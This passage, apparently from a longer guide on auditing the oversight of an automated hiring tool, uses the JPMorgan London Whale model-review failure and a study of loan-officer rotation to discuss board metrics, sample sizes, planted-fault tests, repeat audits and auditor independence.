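*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether human oversight works. An inspector can use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has been trained and whether the system has a stop button. Researchers can also run a test in which they watch people oversee a system for a set period and count how many faulty outputs they detect. The checklist takes few resources, but ineffective oversight can pass it.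 The test needs specialists, and its results may not hold in another workplace or after an update. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running a test when the checklist leaves doubt.

They are discussing people who watch a system while it runs, but a board faces the same choice with an auditor. They also warn that almost any arrangement can look like the best possible one in hindsight. Before the year starts, a board should therefore decide what would count as failure.

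### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. Its Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested the bank's own money, made the trades. One CIO trader in London held such large positions that other traders called him the London Whale.

JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) explains how the bank's independent Model Review Group approved a faulty model for measuring the risk of trades by the Chief Investment Office (CIO). The model calculated value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day, and the bank set limits on that figure. The CIO, whose trades these limits restricted, built the new model itself between August and November 2011.

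The Model Review Group examined the new value-at-risk model from November to January. It focused on the method and on test results the CIO supplied, and left the CIO to run the old and new models side by side. The CIO's own risk managers also relied on the traders' tests. Meanwhile, the CIO as a whole exceeded some of its risk limits. Senior managers temporarily raised the bank-wide limit on value at risk, partly because they expected the new model to produce a lower figure. The reviewers approved the model in late January.

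A correct version would also have given a lower figure, but mistakes in the CIO's implementation lowered it further. The reviewers had noticed that the CIO did the calculation on spreadsheets and that the process was prone to error. The CIO was supposed to automate it but never did, and nobody followed up.

The portfolio roughly tripled between the end of December and the end of March. News reports about the trades appeared in early April, before anyone outside the CIO had examined them closely. The CIO then reviewed its own positions and assured the chief executive that they were manageable. The bank's central risk staff began reviewing the portfolio from the bottom up on 27 April. In early May the bank analysed the model, found the mistakes and went back to the old model.

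The model was only one cause of the losses. JPMorgan Chase also blamed poor trading, the lack of specific limits for this portfolio, and managers who were slow to raise the alarm. The bank called the affair an isolated failure, which it had an obvious interest in believing. Its criticism of its own reviewers is more credible because the bank had nothing to gain from making it.

The Model Review Group had the independence usually recommended for overseers, but it had no test results of its own and didn't check whether the CIO had fixed the problem the group had already found. The portfolio had made a profit every year from 2007 to 2011, about $2 billion in total, and the bank concluded that this record had contributed to lighter scrutiny.

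Afterwards the bank required the group to analyse results independently, approve the monitoring of each model after launch, and follow up on promised fixes. It also set up a team to review how staff used models. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), the board's risk committee was to get more systematic reports on model approvals. Internal audit was to hire people who understood risk and audit the risk managers more systematically. A company with one hiring tool can do the same on a small scale by having someone audit the overseer.

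### Five measures and how they mislead

A board can ask for five figures every six months:

| Measure | Reason to worry | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Systems changed or restricted because of a finding | None for a year or more | A new label on a form counts as much as a new model, and a sound system may need no change |
| Time to close findings | Serious findings that stay open | The average leaves out findings that nobody has closed |
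| Findings closed by accepting the risk | A rising share, or the same risk accepted again and again | An overseer can keep the share low by reporting only what is cheap to fix |
| Problems that outsiders found first | Any serious one | Outsiders may have no way to find problems or report them |
| Access requests refused | Any refusal without a written reason | An overseer who has stopped asking gets no refusals |

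Suppose an overseer reported 12 findings last year. The recruiting team closed eight of them in a median of 18 days, the risk committee accepted one risk, and three findings have been open for more than 200 days. The 18-day median is accurate, but it leaves out the three open findings, which are probably the ones that are expensive to fix, so the board should also ask for the age of the oldest open finding. A list of overdue promises would have made it obvious that the CIO's spreadsheets were still not automated. The overseer should decide when a finding is closed, after testing the fix on new data.

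The number of changes is the most useful of the five measures because it is closest to the overseer's purpose. However, the team may have planned a change anyway and let the overseer take the credit. A director can check by asking the overseer for the last change the operating team argued against, then reading the file. If she can't name one from the past two years, either the tool is unusually good or she has little influence.

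Problems that outsiders find first, like the one JPMorgan learned about from the newspapers, are a warning even when the company fixes them quickly. Finding no such problems is less reassuring, because outsiders may be unable to spot or report them. Rejected applicants see only their own letter, and in New York City most test calls about hiring tools never reached the right department. The log of refused requests is also incomplete. It would not have recorded the Wells Fargo executive who told a manager to stop talking to the chief risk officer. The overseer should therefore also record late and partial answers, and the board should ask her in private whether anyone has discouraged people from speaking to her.

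None of these figures should decide the overseer's bonus. She controls several of them, and she could improve most by reporting fewer difficult findings.

A regulator or a new overseer can check the figures against the records. A regulator might pick one closed finding at random and follow it from the first email to the retest. A new overseer can recalculate the figures in her predecessor's last audit from the raw log. She should do this in her first few months, while any mistakes in it are clearly her predecessor's.

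### How many files to check

Overseers often read a sample of files and report that they found nothing wrong. What this is worth depends on the size of the sample. If a share *p* of all files contains an error, the chance that a random sample of *n* files includes at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 150 files and an error rate of 2%, that is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. Rarer errors are much easier to miss:

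| Share of files with an error | Chance that 150 files include one | Files needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 149 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 53% | 598 |

If the overseer finds no errors in 150 files, she can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 2%. Among 10,000 applicants, there could still be nearly 200 wrong decisions. She should report the 2% limit rather than say the files were clean.

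She can do better if she has an idea where the errors are. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 files are wrong, and all 50 are among the 400 applications that someone edited and scored again. One in eight of the edited files is wrong, so checking 25 of them would give her a 96% chance of finding an error. But she may find nothing if she guesses wrong, so she also needs a general sample.

The overseer has to draw the sample herself, even if she trusts the recruiters. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 files contain an error, and 150 of those 200 are among 1,000 files with missing documents. She asks the team for 150 files, and a recruiter picks only complete ones to save her time. The error rate among complete files is 50 in 9,000, or about 0.6%, so her chance of finding an error falls to 57%, from 95% with a random sample of all the files. A recruiter who wanted to hide the errors could lower it to zero.

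To prevent this, she first checks that the list is complete, for example by comparing its length with the number of confirmation emails the system sent to applicants. She then numbers the rows, has a computer choose 150 at random, and asks for those files the same day, before anyone can tidy them. If the team can't find a file, she records it as missing and doesn't accept a substitute.

### Planted faults and repeat audits

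The arithmetic holds only if the overseer recognises every error she reads. Someone else can test this by planting errors and recording where they are. An internal auditor might copy 20 rejected applications, change each one so that the rejection is clearly wrong, and mix the copies into the overseer's sample. If she flags 14, she catches about 70% of such errors, though with only 20 planted files the true figure could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. At 70%, her chance of spotting at least one error in 150 files falls from 95% to 88% when 2% of files are wrong, and from 53% to 41% when 0.5% are.

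Planted files test only how well the overseer reads. To test her statistics, the auditor can give her a copy of the log in which every woman's score is five points lower and see whether she reports the drop. The auditor should keep a sealed list of the changes and remove them all afterwards. Faults should go only into copies, because an invented applicant in the live system could take a real person's interview.

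The company should tell the overseer that it will occasionally plant faults, or she may reasonably feel that it has set a trap for her. A good score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people plant the faults they can think of. A test at JPMorgan, for example, would not have included a spreadsheet mistake that nobody there had imagined.

A repeat audit can catch some of what planting misses. A second auditor gets the same files and the raw log, but not the first report. Suppose the overseer finds 12 errors and the second auditor finds 10, of which 8 are the same. The second auditor has found two-thirds of the errors the overseer found. If the second auditor also found two-thirds of all errors, there are about 15 (12 × 10 ÷ 8). Together they have found 14, so they have probably missed only one. If just 4 were the same, the estimate would be 30 errors, and they would have missed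 about 12.

The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see, because both auditors will miss them, so it is best to choose a second auditor with a different background. Where the two disagree, they should separate mistakes from matters of judgement, such as whether someone who withdrew counts as an applicant. Repeating everything would double the cost, but repeating a random fifth, as the engineers did with the pollution readings in Gujarat, is enough to make careless work risky.

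### Common failures and what the remedies cost

| Failure | Signs | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer grows close to the team | Findings get milder and fewer, and drafts come back softer after informal talks | Change the lead overseer every few years | The new one has to learn the system |
| Review comes after launch | The usual reply is that a change would be too expensive | Audit a trial version before the company commits itself | A later launch, and a risk that the overseer helps to design the system |
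| The overseer relies on the team's figures | Her tables match the team's exactly, and she has never used the raw log | Direct access to the data, and her own calculations | Time, storage and privacy controls |
| Too little technical skill | Most findings concern missing paperwork, and she misses planted statistical faults | Training, or a borrowed or hired statistician | Fees or salary |
| The operating team stops checking | It no longer reports problems itself, and its routine checks lapse | Keep the team responsible for its own checks, and audit those too | Some duplicated work |

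The best evidence on rotating staff comes from *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008), which studied 100 loan officers and 1,248 business borrowers at a multinational bank in Argentina, using records from December 1997 to December 2004. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and each month rated its risk from 1 (safest) to 5. The bank recommended that no officer handle the same firm for more than three years.

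A loan officer who downgrades a firm shows that she is alert, but also admits that a loan she recommended has gone bad. If the admission hurts her reputation more than the alertness helps it, she gains by staying silent and hoping that the firm recovers. Her successor had no part in the loan and can report the problem without embarrassment, so the officer has a reason to report it first as the handover approaches.

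The researchers compared the officers' ratings with other banks' ratings of the same firms to distinguish changes in the officers' honesty from changes in the firms. During the first two years, the officers' ratings became more favorable and less informative. After allowing for the other banks' ratings, firms the officers rated 2 at the end of the second year were no more likely to default than firms they rated 1, but firms rated 2 at the end of the third year were 28 percentage points more likely to default than those rated 1. The difference may be so large partly because Argentina was heading into an economic crisis.

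Officers who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed about 15% fewer firms, but the damage to their careers was two to four times as great when a successor exposed the problem instead. Ratings also improved in the third year for firms that stayed with the same officer, so the effect came from the prospect of a handover rather than an actual handover. Computer-generated ratings that excluded the officers' judgement showed no such pattern. Hertzberg and colleagues published the study in 2010 with the same main conclusion.

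The study is convincing evidence that people report more honestly when they expect a successor to look at their work. But the loan officers were reporting on their own loans, so they resemble recruiters who monitor their own tool more than an independent overseer. The study didn't test whether auditors become too friendly with the people they audit. It applies most directly to an overseer who has passed the same tool three years running and would have to admit she missed something. The oldest quarter of the loan officers, whose reputations were presumably settled, did not change their ratings as a handover approached, so rotation may also have little effect on a senior overseer near retirement.

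Hertzberg and colleagues could not say whether three years is the best interval. In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) used data on individual loans to show that rotation can also hurt performance. They point out that when information is hard to verify, a company can't tell whether the old or the new employee is to blame for a bad result, so both may make less effort. An overseer should therefore leave her successor the raw data, her calculations and a dated list of open questions. The company can also replace the lead overseer and keep the analyst, so that someone still remembers what "closed" means in the log.

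Some closeness between the overseer and the people she audits is useful. Schuett cites a 2012 study of computer-system audits in which auditors' technical competence and their good relations with the people they audited both contributed to quality. The overseer can still have lunch with the recruiters. A finding that disappears between the draft and the final report without new evidence is a warning sign, so she should keep the drafts.

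The overseer should test a hiring tool before the company signs a contract, mainly because the company has more bargaining power then. Vendors will often agree to change a tool to win the sale. A year later, recruiters have reorganised their work around it, and the same change means retraining people and renegotiating the price. The overseer should test a trial version on past applications and describe the faults she finds, but leave the fixes to others.

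Relying on the team's figures is dangerous even when someone checks them. At JPMorgan, traders valued their own positions, and a control group in the finance department checked that each value was within an accepted range. Emails and recordings later suggested that the traders may have chosen values that hid part of their losses. The bank restated its results for the quarter and switched to outside prices. Every value can be within the accepted range even if nearly all of them are skewed in the same direction. Similarly, recruiters can have a plausible reason for each override even if most of their overrides favour men.

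It is less clear how often operating teams stop checking because someone else does it. Loan officers at the Swiss banks inflated ratings that needed approval but showed no sign of working less carefully. The CIO's case is more worrying because the Model Review Group assumed that the CIO's systems were as sound as those usually found elsewhere in the bank, while the CIO's risk managers assumed that the traders had tested the model properly. A company can make this less likely by writing down who performs each check and asking that person for the latest result. It can also give the recruiting team credit for problems it reports before the overseer finds them. If the team reported six problems last year and none this year, its tool may have improved or it may have stopped looking. The overseer can find out which by repeating one of the team's checks.
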